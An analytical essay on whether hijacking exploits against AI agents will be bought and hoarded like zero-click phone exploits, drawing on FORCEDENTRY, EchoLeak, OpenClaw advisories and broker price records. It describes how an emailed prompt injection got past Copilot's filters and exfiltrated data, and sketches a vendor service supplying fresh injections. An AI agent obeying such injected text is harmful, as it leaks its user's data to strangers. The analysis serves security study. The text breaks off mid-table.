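# Will Exploits Against AI Agents Be Traded Like Zero-Click Phone Exploits?

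## Zero-click phone exploits and hijacked AI agents

A zero-click exploit breaks into a device without any action by its owner, such as tapping a link or opening an attachment. Specialised firms buy these exploits for phones, hide them from the manufacturer so that they keep working, and sell their use to governments at prices in the millions of dollars. AI agents are language models connected to tools that let them read a person's data and act on that person's behalf. They are vulnerable to similar attacks, in which an agent receives a message and acts for its sender without the user noticing. Whether governments and their suppliers will buy and hoard these attacks as they do phone exploits depends on markets as much as on software.

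### A phone exploit at work

In March 2021 researchers at the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital espionage, examined a Saudi activist's phone and found Pegasus, spyware made by NSO Group. When they later re-examined a backup of the phone, they noticed files disguised as GIF images that had arrived just before the infection. In *FORCEDENTRY*, Marczak, Scott-Railton and colleagues (2021) attributed the files to NSO with high confidence and judged that the company's method had been in use since at least February. The Citizen Lab sent the files to Apple on 7 September, and Apple released a fix on 13 September.

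This case illustrates most of the trade's vocabulary. A *vulnerability* is a flaw in a system that lets someone do what its owner did not permit. This one was in Apple's software for drawing images. Beer and Groß (2021), of Google's Project Zero team, traced it to a few lines of code that add up sizes. The total could exceed the largest number the program could store and wrap around to a small one, so the program set aside too little memory and wrote past the end of it. An *exploit* is a working method of using such a flaw to achieve a result. NSO's exploit used over 70,000 drawing commands to simulate a small computer inside the image decoder. That computer then ran the first steps of another exploit, for breaking out of the restricted process in which the phone handled the image. Exploits linked this way form an *exploit chain*.

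The attack was *zero-click* because iMessage, Apple's messaging service, processed any incoming GIF before showing the message. An attacker needed only the target's phone number or Apple username. Beer and Groß contrast this with a 2016 attack that worked only if NSO's targets tapped a link sent by text message.

It was also a *zero-day*, a term with more than one definition. The UK government's *The Pall Mall Process* (2025), the declaration of an international conference on commercial hacking tools, applies it to any exploit for which no fix is yet available. By that definition, FORCEDENTRY remained a zero-day for the six days between Citizen Lab's report and Apple's fix. The narrower definition is a flaw the maker does not yet know about. This is more useful for discussing markets, because an exploit starts to lose its value to a buyer on the day the maker learns of the flaw.

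*Buying Spying* (Huntley, 2024), which summarizes what Google's threat analysts have learned by tracking about 40 surveillance companies, describes four groups in this trade. Researchers find the flaws. *Exploit brokers* buy exploits and resell them, usually to governments or their suppliers. *Spyware vendors* such as NSO build a finished surveillance product around the exploits, and government customers choose the targets and run the operations. A researcher who wants the flaw fixed can instead report it to the maker and may receive a reward, called a *bug bounty*. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 zero-days that attackers used during 2025 and, for the first time since Google began counting, attributed more of them to spyware vendors than to state espionage groups.

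### Two kinds of flaw in an agent

*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, defines an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus the software that gives it tools. That software, often called the *harness*, handles memory, permissions and logins, and runs commands. NIST separates the risks that agents share with other software, such as a broken login check, from the new ones that the model introduces.

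Harness bugs are plentiful. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that connects a language model to a user's files, command line and messaging accounts, received 470 security advisories between 31 January and 15 April 2026. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu sorted them by component in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026). The gateway that passes messages between the parts of the system accounted for 121. Another 119 concerned the channels that receive outside messages, where the recurring mistake was identifying trusted senders by details that senders could change. Programmers have made and fixed this type of error for decades. Only 11 advisories, or 2.3%, concerned the text that the model reads.

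The low figure is a poor guide to how much that text matters, because an advisory usually names a component and the version that repairs it. This format suits a faulty permission check far better than a model's general tendency to follow instructions wherever they turn up. *Prompt injection* is text placed where an agent will read it and written so that the agent follows it as an instruction. When it succeeds, the attacker has *hijacked* the agent, which now works for the attacker instead of its user.

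NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models. At least one attempt succeeded against each model, though the number of successes varied widely.

CVE, the public catalogue that gives each known vulnerability a number, now includes both kinds of flaw. *AgentLens* (2026), a paper on automated security audits of agents, lists one entry for a coding agent that loaded program modules an attacker had planted in the user's workspace, and another for Roo-Code, also a coding agent, which followed instructions hidden in a project's documentation. Both entries are labelled "code injection". The first flaw is in the harness, which a programmer can stop from loading the planted modules. The second is harder to fix because people want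 coding agents to read documentation.

Many failures need some of both. In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) reviewed 162 Reddit posts and 180 developer issue reports about OpenClaw. They found 521 instances of 59 standard types of software weakness, mostly access control failures, sensitive data leaks, injection and unsafe command execution. The study did not test whether the reported problems could be exploited. In one example, passwords leak without any attacker's code, even though every component does roughly what it should. A user asks the agent to debug a project, and the agent opens the configuration files and includes the passwords from them in its answer.

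### Why there is no faulty line to repair

Apple could end FORCEDENTRY by correcting the code that handled the image, but prompt injection has no equivalent piece of code to correct. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an essay published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025 and written by its technical director for platforms research, David C, explains why. In his example, a recruiter asks a language model whether a CV meets the requirements of a job, and the candidate has hidden a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it. The recruiter sees the request as an instruction and the CV as data, but the model receives both as one run of text and predicts what comes next.

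Older attacks also made software treat data as instructions. In SQL injection, which troubled websites for years, an attacker types database commands into a web form. It is now rare because database software can mark input as data and never execute it. David C thinks prompt injection may never be fixed as cleanly, since a language model has no distinction between data and instructions to enforce. He prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a trusted program that outsiders can always trick into misusing its authority, and to limit that authority.

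Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, gave the argument a mathematical form. A language model converts each word into a list of numbers, and it uses the same conversion whether the word came from the developer or from a stranger's email. Suppose someone must guess from the numbers alone which of the two it was, with both equally likely. The lowest error rate that any method can reach is

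P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations lie: 0 if they are identical, 1 if they never overlap. Instructions and emails share a vocabulary, so they do overlap, TV stays below 1, and the error never reaches zero. (For the representations deeper in the network, which context has reshaped, the paper assumes the overlap.) To take an invented figure, a TV of 0.98 would leave an error of 1%. That is tolerable in a spam filter and much less so in a lock that an attacker can try all day.

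The rest of the proof shows that untrusted text feeds into the same computation that decides whether to call a tool, and that finite training cannot cover the unlimited number of ways to encode the same content. Pant and colleagues conclude that nothing inside that computation can guarantee that tool-call decisions depend only on what a text means, not on how it is encoded.

This result rules out a guarantee of security but leaves open how rare successful attacks might become, which is what a buyer would care about. It also does not apply where a program outside the model decides which actions to allow, or where trusted and untrusted text go through separate channels. Pant and colleagues compare the situation with buffer overflows, the family of memory errors that includes the FORCEDENTRY flaw. Buffer overflows also arise from mixing code and data, and containing them took about three decades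 of layered defences. Researchers seem to have similar expectations for agents. *SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection, reports broad agreement that the problem is "not solvable, only containable".

### EchoLeak

The agent attack that most resembles a zero-click phone exploit is EchoLeak, disclosed in June 2025 as CVE-2025-32711. It targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers office workers' questions by searching their mail, files and chats. Aim Labs, the research arm of a security company, found the flaw and reported it privately to Microsoft, which fixed it on its own servers before anyone published the details. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstructed the attack, which has three stages.

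Someone outside the organisation, with no access to Copilot, sends an email. It contains only text that looks like ordinary business correspondence, with no malware.

Later, the employee asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot gathers material for its answer, including the email, and the model follows the email's instructions as though they came from the user. It picks out sensitive details from the other material.

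Copilot's answer contains those details in a form that makes the employee's own software send them to an outside server when it displays the answer, without the employee clicking anything.

Microsoft had safeguards at several points along this path, including a filter meant to catch injected instructions, but the attack got past all of them. In the finders' own account, *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Ravia (2025) counts three distinct vulnerabilities in the main chain and describes a mixture of traditional web flaws with prompt injection at the core. EchoLeak was therefore an exploit chain in the same sense as FORCEDENTRY, except that one of its links was persuasive text. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft's changes included stricter filtering of outside content and options to keep external messages away from Copilot in some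 settings. These changes make the attack harder, but they do not give the model a way to tell a colleague's request from a stranger's.

Attacks on agents had also gone from needing one click to needing none, as phone exploits had earlier. *Trust No AI* (2024) records a Copilot flaw from February 2024 whose exploit also began with an email and collected data from the victim's inbox, but the victim had to click a link to send the data out. The software developer Willison (2025) saw EchoLeak as an extended version of an attack already known from a dozen products. He expects the same problem in any system that can access private data, is exposed to text from strangers and can send information out.

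EchoLeak was more limited than FORCEDENTRY. NSO's exploit put spyware on the phone, while EchoLeak could reach only what Copilot had in its context when it answered, and the attacker had to wait for the employee to ask something that would bring up the email. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10, but the US national vulnerability database lists it at 7.5. Reddy and Gujral call it the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, meaning that the product was in commercial use, but Microsoft knew of no customer who had been attacked this way. EchoLeak shows that exploits of this kind can exist, but it is not evidence of a trade in them, because its finders reported it instead of selling it.

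### What would count as the same market

The forecast question is whether exploits that hijack AI agents will be traded like zero-click phone exploits. Five signs would show that trade in these exploits is following the phone market, and public evidence can count for or against each sign.

1. Brokers post prices for them. A standing public offer from a firm that resells to governments or their suppliers would count. A bug bounty would not, however large, and the UK government definition of the exploit marketplace likewise leaves out payments made for defence.

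2. Exclusive sales occur, meaning that the seller promises to sell the exploit to no one else. This is a separate mark because sellers have reason to do the opposite: Chatham House, the London policy institute, observes that the money on offer and the secrecy of the market encourage researchers to sell a single vulnerability several times. A buyer who pays extra for exclusivity must also expect that nobody else will find the same thing soon.

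3. Buyers hold stockpiles of working, undisclosed exploits for later use. Owners do not advertise these, so the evidence will mostly be indirect: a leak, a court record, or signs that one method worked for a long time before its discovery. NSO had about seven months of use from FORCEDENTRY before Apple heard of it.

4. Vendors package them into products for governments. In the phone trade, as Huntley describes it, the customer gets the exploit chain, the spyware, the servers to run it and the tools to sort what it collects. DFRLab's *Mythical Beasts and Where to Find Them* (2024) puts the number of countries known to have bought commercial spyware at 80 or more. Criminals who use prompt injection on their own account would not meet this mark.

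5. Prices rise as targets harden. DFRLab cites press reports of such a rise for zero-days in general, and a likely reason is visible in the phone chains that Charrier and colleagues examined, several of which needed three or more vulnerabilities to reach a single goal. For agents, the comparison has to be between like and like: the same result against the same product, before and after its defences improve.

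The answers may differ for the two kinds of flaw. A bug that lets an attacker run commands through an agent's harness is the kind of flaw brokers already trade, only in new software. A reliable prompt injection against a widely used assistant would be a new type of good. It is text that a buyer can read in a minute, and the assistant's developer may weaken it unknowingly by retraining the model. A posted price for the injection would therefore be much stronger evidence that agent hijacking has a market of its own than a posted price for the harness bug, which would satisfy the first mark only in a weak sense.

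## What makes an exploit worth keeping and selling

Anyone who stockpiles an exploit is betting that it will still work and still be secret later. The odds depend on how quickly exploits of that kind stop working, how much upkeep they need, and how often using one exposes it. Sellers must also convince a buyer that an exploit is worth the price before revealing how it works.

### Four goods, four prices

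People who argue about the price of an exploit are often talking about different goods. Ellis (2026), in *What Is a Bug Worth?*, separates four of them:

- A *defect* is the flaw itself. Bug bounty programmes buy defects.
- An *exploit primitive*, or component, is a tested way of getting some capability out of the defect, such as writing to a chosen place in memory. Brokers and people who assemble chains buy components, and the prices seldom become public.
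- A *chain* of such components is what governments and spyware vendors buy.
- *Access* is the target's data, messages or logged-in session, which is what the final customer wanted all along.

Ellis said in an interview with Open Source Security (2026) that he is best known as the founder of Bugcrowd, a bug bounty company, so his own business deals in defects, the cheapest of the four. As an example of access, he cites the March 2025 US indictment of staff at i-Soon, a Chinese contractor, which recorded prices of $10,000 to $75,000 per compromised email account. The customer was paying for the mailbox, so it made little difference whether i-Soon had used a zero-day or a stolen password.

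EchoLeak can be divided in the same way. The defect was that the model would follow instructions in a stranger's email, the wording that got past Microsoft's filter was one component of the chain, and the access was whatever Copilot had gathered from the employee's files. A bounty for reporting the defect would be weak evidence of what a spyware vendor might pay for the chain, because the vendor would need the whole chain to work repeatedly and in secret.

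### What moves the price

Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, write the price of any such good as

P = f(U, S, X, R, A)

The function f is unspecified, so nobody can calculate a price from it. Its inputs are more useful as a list of things to ask about.

U is utility, or how much the result is worth to the buyer. A police force and a ransomware gang may value the same phone exploit chain very differently. S is scarcity, or how hard it would be to get another exploit that does the same job. X covers exclusivity and the operational constraints that come with it, such as the need to stay undetected. R covers the legal risk of the deal and the risk that the flaw becomes public. A stands for available substitutes. If a phishing email or a bribed employee would produce the same data, the exploit cannot cost much more than they do.

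The list omits the cost of making the exploit, which Pesoli and colleagues argue limits supply but does not set the price. They cite Anthropic, which spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to have a model write exploits for the Firefox browser and got two crude ones. Both worked only in a test environment with security features removed, and Firefox's other defences would have stopped them, so a government would have had no use for either. Pesoli and colleagues therefore expect that as discovery gets cheaper, unverified bug reports will lose value while reliable exploit chains keep theirs.

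A prompt injection that took an afternoon to write could still fetch a high price if it worked every time against a valuable target and nobody else had one. But if most competent attackers could write their own in an afternoon, the price would be low because substitutes would be plentiful.

### How long a secret lasts

The best public evidence on how long exploits last comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Ablon and Bogart obtained records of 207 exploits, covering 2002 to 2016, from a research group they call BUSBY. Some of BUSBY's members had worked for governments, and governments use many of its products. Ablon and Bogart counted an exploit as dead once an outsider had publicly disclosed a vulnerability it relied on.

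Ablon and Bogart estimated that the 127 exploits with a known starting date and a clear status had a mean life of 6.9 years from discovery, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years. (Ellis gives 6.9 years as the median, which was actually 5.07.) A quarter died within about 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. About half of the 127 were still alive when the study ended, so Ablon and Bogart had to extrapolate, using a model that assumes a constant risk of death over time.

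They also calculated what share of BUSBY's stockpiled vulnerabilities outsiders found and disclosed. The share was 5.76% in the median year, 0.87% over 90 days, and about 40% over the full 14 years.

These results don't fit together neatly. If the risk is constant, a mean life of 6.9 years implies that about 13.5% of exploits die each year, more than twice the median yearly rate of 5.76%. Much of the gap probably comes from how the two figures were calculated. The survival estimate leaves out exploits whose status was uncertain and those that the software's maker had removed by accident while revising the code. The yearly rate includes both groups in the stockpile, and because it is a median, a few bad years barely affect it.

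In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) measured rediscovery using software makers' records. They found that two parties had independently reported the same serious vulnerability in 12.7% of more than 2,600 records. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser (195 of 1,798), 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android (77 of 352). It was 3.4% for OpenSSL, a library that encrypts internet traffic, but that was only two cases out of 57.

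The two studies differ partly because they observed different bugs. BUSBY's researchers were building exploits for private use, and Ablon and Bogart suggest that such people look for different flaws and use different methods from those who report bugs to vendors. Many reported bugs come from automated testing tools that anyone can run, and two people running the same tool are likely to find the same bugs.

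The studies also counted different events. Herr and colleagues could see a second report only if it arrived between the first report and the public announcement, since after that nobody has a reason to report the bug again. More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. Herr and colleagues call their rates annualized when comparing them with RAND's, but they calculated the share of all records that had a duplicate, not the yearly risk that someone else will find a bug that is being kept secret.

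Neither study could detect a rival who finds the flaw and tells no one. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, an article about how the US government decides which flaws to disclose, makes this point about the RAND data. It notes that critics of stockpiling worry most about foreign agencies that work in secret, and that public disclosure is only a proxy for what those agencies know. Ellis treats 10% to 22% a year as a minimum today, because AI now helps everyone search for flaws.

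Rediscovery is harder to define for exploits against agents. Two attackers will rarely write the same injection word for word, but their texts may rely on the same weakness in the model, so a provider that trains the model to resist one may also make the other less effective. Similarly, the researchers whom Ablon and Bogart interviewed said that once a bug in one part of a program becomes public, others search that part and find nearby bugs. They also said that most of their exploits stop working because of routine code changes, and fewer because a rival discovers them. Retraining a model is a routine change of this kind, and it alters the whole model at once.

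### A worked comparison

The following figures illustrate how much an exploit's lifetime affects its price. They compare a phone exploit with RAND's mean life of 6.9 years to a prompt injection with a half-life of 30 days, a number chosen only for the arithmetic.

If the risk that an exploit stops working is constant over time, its mean life is its half-life divided by about 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. The injection lasts 43 days on average, or 1.4 months, and the phone exploit about 83 months. If a month of use is worth the same for both, the phone exploit is worth about 58 times as much.

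That ratio applies to a buyer who can use the exploit for as long as it works, but few buyers plan that far ahead. Ablon and Bogart report that exploit leases, which are usually exclusive, typically run about two years. One team told them customers were happy if an exploit lasted 12 months. Counting only the benefit within those periods shrinks the gap considerably.

| Buyer's horizon | Months of use, phone exploit | Months of use, injection | Ratio |
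|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 83 | 1.4 | 58 |
| Two years | 20.8 | 1.4 | 15 |
| One year | 11.2 | 1.4 | 8 |

Exploits bought from outsiders may also have shorter lives than those a team finds itself. BUSBY had acquired nine from outsiders. Code revisions removed two, and the other seven lasted an average of 521 days. That lifetime gives a ratio of 12, even with no limit on the horizon. Seven is a very small sample, but a buyer in this market might reasonably give the 521-day average more weight than the 6.9 years, which describe exploits that a skilled team found for itself.

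A short life greatly lowers an injection's value but doesn't make it worthless. For a buyer with a one-year horizon, the injection would be worth as much as the phone exploit if a month of access to the agent were worth eight times a month of access to the phone.

### Upkeep and reliability

These sums leave out maintenance, which Ellis argues is the cost outsiders most often forget. Any update to the phone may change something the exploit relies on, so its owner has to keep testing and repairing it. He estimates that on the best-defended targets, within 12 to 18 months of an exploit chain entering service, maintenance has cost more than finding and building the chain combined. He gives the example of a $7 million chain that needs $200,000 of work a month. At that rate, the total spent on maintenance would match the purchase price after 35 months.

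Let v be the value of a month's use, m the monthly upkeep and L the expected life in months. Before subtracting the purchase price, the exploit is worth

(v − m) × L

and a long life helps only if v is larger than m.

Maintaining a prompt injection is nearly the same as replacing it, because when one stops working, its holder writes another. If each attack lasts 43 days, the mean, a buyer needs eight or nine in succession to cover a year. If each one costs little, the year's supply may be cheaper than maintaining a single phone exploit chain. Such a buyer would want to be sure of getting the next attack and would have less reason to stockpile them.

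Reliability matters as much as lifetime, because every use risks exposure. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and exposes the exploit with probability d, regardless of what happened before. The buyer can then expect 1/d attempts before exposure, and

p/d

successes. To take invented numbers, an exploit that works 90% of the time and has one chance in a thousand of exposure per attempt yields 900 successes. One that works 30% of the time and has a 5% chance of exposure yields six.

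In practice p and d are linked, because people often notice an exploit when it fails. A phone crashes, or someone reads an odd email that the agent didn't act on. Suppose one failure in ten exposes the exploit and successes never do. An exploit with a 50% success rate then succeeds ten times on average before it is exposed, and one with a 90% success rate succeeds 90 times. The buyer gets nine times as much use from a success rate less than twice as high.

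This is why exploit developers test so thoroughly. Some of the developers Ablon and Bogart describe run an exploit about a thousand times against each version and configuration of the target. An attacker whose exploit is exposed loses it, and the exposure can also reveal who the attacker is and which techniques they use elsewhere. For that reason, Ellis calls a burned exploit "worse than worthless."

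An intelligence service that wants one minister's mail cares less about an exploit's success rate over many attempts than about whether the first attempt will work. NIST's hijacking contest, in which attackers hijacked every model at least once, is poor evidence of first-attempt success. An attack that needed hundreds of tries against one person would leave hundreds of suspicious messages behind. Which of these hypothetical cases is closer to the truth depends on the measured success rates of injections and how long they keep working.

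### Proving that it works

Herr and colleagues compare a vulnerability to the location of buried treasure. The finder must choose whom to tell and prove that the secret is true. But a buyer who has learned the secret no longer needs to pay for it, and a seller who reveals nothing is asking for a lot of trust. Even a hint may spoil the sale. Experienced developers told Ablon and Bogart that they can sometimes find a bug from only a hint that a piece of code contains one.

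The exploit trade handles this with staged payments and reputation. Ellis cites the terms that Maor Shwartz, a former broker, disclosed at a security conference in 2019. The buyer paid nothing in advance and had about 14 days to test the exploit. If it passed, the buyer paid part of the price then and the rest over three to six months. On deals below $100,000, the buyer paid only after the tests. These terms leave most of the risk with the seller, who hands over a working exploit and waits for the money.

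Sellers accept this from customers they expect to deal with again. One research group told Ablon and Bogart that it sold to only three or four customers. In an interview paraphrased by Ellis, Mark Dowd, a security researcher whose former company sold to governments, said the company met new customers almost entirely through introductions from existing ones.

Exclusivity is harder to secure, because an exploit is information, which many people can have at once. Buyers in the RAND study generally demanded exclusivity, but sellers admitted that they could not enforce the licences restricting what customers did with an exploit. One team complained that brokers had sold its work to several parties or shared it with their own partners.

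Prompt injection makes both problems worse. If the buyer sets up a test account with a secret in it and asks the seller to steal the secret through the agent, the seller must send a message that the buyer can read and copy in seconds. A complex phone exploit chain also leaves traces on the target device, but working out how it operates from those traces takes skill and time. If the seller instead demonstrates the injection on its own machine, the buyer can't know that the agent there is the standard one.

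A trusted intermediary could run the test for both sides, as brokers do now, but it could do little about what happens afterwards. A seller who has promised exclusivity can reword the text and sell it to someone else as a different attack, and it would be hard to say whether that broke the promise. Ablon and Bogart found that developers of ordinary exploits sometimes sell similar ones to different customers, but generally only if the discovery of one is unlikely to lead to the other. A seller could seldom be confident of that with two wordings of the same attack. A careful buyer would therefore pay little extra for an exclusive text, which removes much of the reason to hoard one.

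### Why a market might form anyway

All of this makes trade in single injections less likely, but there are three reasons to think a market for agent exploits could still develop.

Agents may be worth more to break into than phones. A company's assistant can often read shared files and colleagues' documents as well as its user's mail, and some agents can also send messages, change code or spend money. Dowd, in Ellis's paraphrase, asks why someone who wants a target's location, emails and messages would attack the phone when copies of them are in the cloud. An agent with permission to search those copies would be a convenient way in. Phones still have some advantages for a spy, such as a microphone that goes wherever the target goes. But a buyer who wants documents might well value a month inside a privileged agent at several times a month inside a phone. The worked comparison requires a factor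 of eight.

Another reason is that harness bugs resemble what brokers already trade. Such a bug behaves the same way each time and lasts until someone changes the code, so a broker would mainly worry about how fast the code changes and how many people are searching it. Herr and colleagues mention a simulation by the bug bounty company HackerOne and academic researchers, in which rediscovery was 9% for immature software and below 1% for hardened software. OpenClaw, which has hundreds of security advisories, is clearly immature. A flaw in such a project could be easy to find but bad to store, whereas one in a commercial harness that changes more slowly might last for years.

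Vendors may sell a service that produces attacks. A vendor would use a tool or a team to write new injections against a given assistant, test them, and replace each one when it stops working. The customer would either name a target and receive the target's data, or subscribe to a steady supply of working injections.

This would get around several of the difficulties. The short life of each text matters less when another is ready. The vendor can prove its ability by breaking into the buyer's test accounts as often as the buyer likes, and each demonstration reveals one text but not the method. The vendor can also spread the cost of the method over many customers, which it could not do after selling an exclusive exploit.

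The phone trade has already moved some way in this direction. According to Ellis, spyware vendors recover the cost of one chain by charging many governments recurring fees, and makers of chains for the most demanding customers sell them with maintenance contracts. Services also seem to pay better than exploits. One group told Ablon and Bogart that developing exploits brought in only 6% or 7% of its revenue, and that most of the rest came from consulting and tools.

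Two things could undermine a service of this kind. First, a provider that collects enough of the texts may be able to train its model against the technique that produced them, and the vendor would then lose its existing texts and its way of making new ones at the same time. The business therefore depends on techniques outlasting the individual texts made with them. Second, if a general-purpose AI model can write effective injections for anyone who asks, customers have a cheap substitute, and the vendor can charge only for being more reliable or harder to trace.

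### What each view predicts

The argument that single texts will not be traded does not rule out a market in harness exploits or in services. The three views lead to different expectations about the five signs of a phone-like market.

| Sign | Injections spoil too fast to sell | Harness exploits trade like other bugs | Vendors sell a supply of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posted prices | Bounties, but no standing broker offers for injections | Brokers add agent software to their existing lists | Fees per target or per year, mostly private |
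| Exclusive sales | Rare, because buyers assume that copies exist | Normal | Limits on the number of customers, if anything |
| Stockpiles | Small; attackers write texts when they need them | Buyers store exploits for slow-changing products | The vendor guards a method and customers store little |
| Products for governments | Injection appears as a minor feature of other tools | Agent exploits become links in existing spyware chains | Vendors promise access to a named assistant |
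| Prices as defences improve | Little change, as attackers turn to substitutes | Prices rise | Prices rise only if customers cannot produce attacks themselves |

A broker's standing offer of several hundred thousand dollars for exclusive rights to a single injection text would be strong evidence against the view that such texts stop working too soon to sell. A service that carried out attacks for its customers would be the hardest arrangement to detect from outside, because the customers might never hold an exploit that could leak. The most likely evidence of such a service would be a series of differently worded attacks on one assistant, against unrelated targets, that all used the same unpublished technique.

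## How the market for phone exploits grew

Brokers and their customers have little reason to publish what they pay. A few brokers post offers to attract sellers, and other figures became public through company lawsuits and investigations. These records cover a small part of the trade, but they show prices rising for a decade while phones became harder to break into.

### Advertised prices

In September 2015 Zerodium, a new broker, offered $1 million for a way to take control of the latest iPhones remotely. Fortune (2015) could not tell whether the offer was genuine or a publicity stunt, and Zerodium kept the right to refuse any submission for any reason. In November it published a price list for exploits in many kinds of software, a move Paganini called exceptional in *Zerodium price list for secret Hacking methods* (2015). In September 2016 Zerodium tripled its regular price for an iPhone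 exploit from $500,000 to $1.5 million, according to Reisinger's *How to Make $1.5 Million Hacking the iPhone and iPad* (2016). By 2019 it was offering $2 million for a zero-click iPhone exploit, according to Schneier on Security's *Prices for Zero-Day Exploits Are Rising*.

Competitors offered more. Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, first offered up to $3 million for iPhone and Android exploits, the highest public price at the time, according to Vice's *Startup Offers $3 Million to Anyone Who Can Hack the iPhone*. In 2024 it offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone exploits, 9to5Mac reported. Its top price that year was $9 million, for a zero-click exploit chain delivered by text message, according to SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*. ForkLog later found Crowdfense still offering up to $7 million for iPhone exploits.

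In 2023, the Russian broker Operation Zero advertised $20 million for exploit chains against iPhones and Android phones. Another broker, a startup in the United Arab Emirates called Advanced Security Solutions, offered the same amount in August 2025 for tools that could hack any smartphone, according to the TechCrunch report *New zero-day startup offers $20 million for tools*.

Brokers define their products differently, so following one firm's prices over time is safer than comparing firms. Zerodium's top iPhone price quadrupled between 2016 and 2019. Crowdfense's top price for a zero-click phone chain tripled between 2019 and 2024, or about 25% growth a year.

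Better phone security explains some of the rise in prices. The TechCrunch report cites it along with higher demand. But in 2019 Zerodium also doubled its top price for a Windows exploit to $1 million and raised its price for bypassing a phone's PIN from $15,000 to as much as $100,000, SecurityWeek reported. Increases across such different products suggest that buyers were also spending more, or that brokers were competing harder for sellers. 9to5Mac's *iOS and Android security is driving up the price* cites Russia's invasion of Ukraine as another reason WhatsApp exploits became more expensive. Sergey Zelenyuk, who owns Operation Zero, said that his $20 million offer might be temporary and that prices depended heavily on what was available, according to Cyber Security News. The price lists alone can't show how much each cause contributed.

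Advertised maximums also don't show what brokers pay. They apply to the best exploits, and much of what researchers bring is worse. Crowdfense's 2024 range began at $10,000, and the company said it would price partial chains in proportion, Security Affairs reported. Advertising a large sum also costs nothing and attracts attention. CPO Magazine thought the simplest explanation of Operation Zero's $20 million offer was that the company never meant to pay anything close to it. Advertised prices can also be too low. Zelenyuk told TechCrunch that Zerodium and Crowdfense were probably paying more than their outdated lists showed, according to SecurityWeek.

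An offer from 2026 shows why none of these numbers should be taken at face value. IRIS C2, a company in Virginia, advertised payouts of $10,000 to $7 million, a range much like Crowdfense's. Krebs on Security (2026) traced the company to two men who had pleaded guilty to telecommunications fraud and had previously set up fake intelligence companies. The business behind IRIS C2 was a registered federal contractor but appeared to have no direct government contracts. Krebs on Security notes that many real contractors buy exclusive rights to exploits, but that none advertise so openly.

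### What one seller received

The best-documented sales are those of Peter Williams, who became general manager of Trenchant, a business owned by the US defence contractor L3Harris. Trenchant makes exploits and sells them only to the US government and its allies. Between 2022 and 2025 Williams stole at least eight of its tools and sold them to Operation Zero under the name John Taylor. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* gives terms from the court papers:

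- The first contract, in 2022, was for about $240,000.
- A contract of December 2023 promised $2 million for a single tool.
- A contract of June 2025 promised $500,000, with $300,000 in one payment and two later payments of $100,000.
- In one deal Williams agreed to provide at least three months of support at $10,000 a month.

Operation Zero generally paid part of the price after confirming that the code worked, and owed the rest only if the code kept working. The contracts promised more than $4 million in total, but the court papers record only upfront payments, worth a little over $1.3 million. Across the eight tools, the average was about $500,000 promised and $160,000 in recorded payments, though neither figure was an agreed price. If Williams received nothing beyond the $1.3 million, Operation Zero never paid the $2 million contract in full.

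That contract is nevertheless the best evidence that public offers can be real. Its value matched an offer that Operation Zero had advertised in September 2023, but was only a tenth of the firm's $20 million headline figure from that year. A seller who looked only at the headline figure would have expected far too much.

Prosecutors called the goods "cyber-exploit components" in the US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, but the US State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) calls them zero-day exploits. If the prosecutors' term is more exact, these prices are a poor guide to the prices of complete chains, which cost much more. The support fee also suggests that the goods were components, since it was a twentieth of the $200,000 a month in Ellis's example of maintaining a full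 chain.

Stolen goods are a poor guide to price for other reasons too. Williams had not paid to develop the tools, so he could profit at almost any price. He was hiding his identity, which made it risky to approach several buyers and impossible to sue one that didn't pay. He also could not offer real exclusivity, because Trenchant's own customers were meant to have the same tools. All this would have pushed his prices down. But Operation Zero said it would not deal with NATO countries, and a broker with so few Western suppliers might have paid extra for American work.

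Williams admitted that the thefts had cost Trenchant $35 million, about 27 times what the records show he received. Zero Day could not establish how he arrived at that figure, and his lawyer complained of having little chance to question the company's account of its losses. A large gap is still plausible, because a buyer pays for one more copy of a tool, while the maker may lose its sales to every customer if the tool spreads and someone exposes it.

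The tools spread. Trenchant learned in October 2024 that a foreign broker was selling a component of one of its products. Williams also discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold, but he kept selling to Operation Zero.

### What NSO sold, and what it cost

WhatsApp sued NSO Group in 2019 over attacks on about 1,400 of its users. The attack began with a fake WhatsApp call that the target didn't have to answer. Messages sent with it made the phone contact another server and download the Pegasus spyware. The lawsuit brought out NSO's internal names for three successive exploits that used WhatsApp in this way. The Record's *1,400 Pegasus spyware infections detailed in WhatsApp's lawsuit filings* and CyberScoop's *NSO Group used WhatsApp exploits after the messaging app sued* give their history:

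| Exploit | Entered use | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Heaven | Shortly after tests in April 2018 | WhatsApp updates in September and December 2018 |
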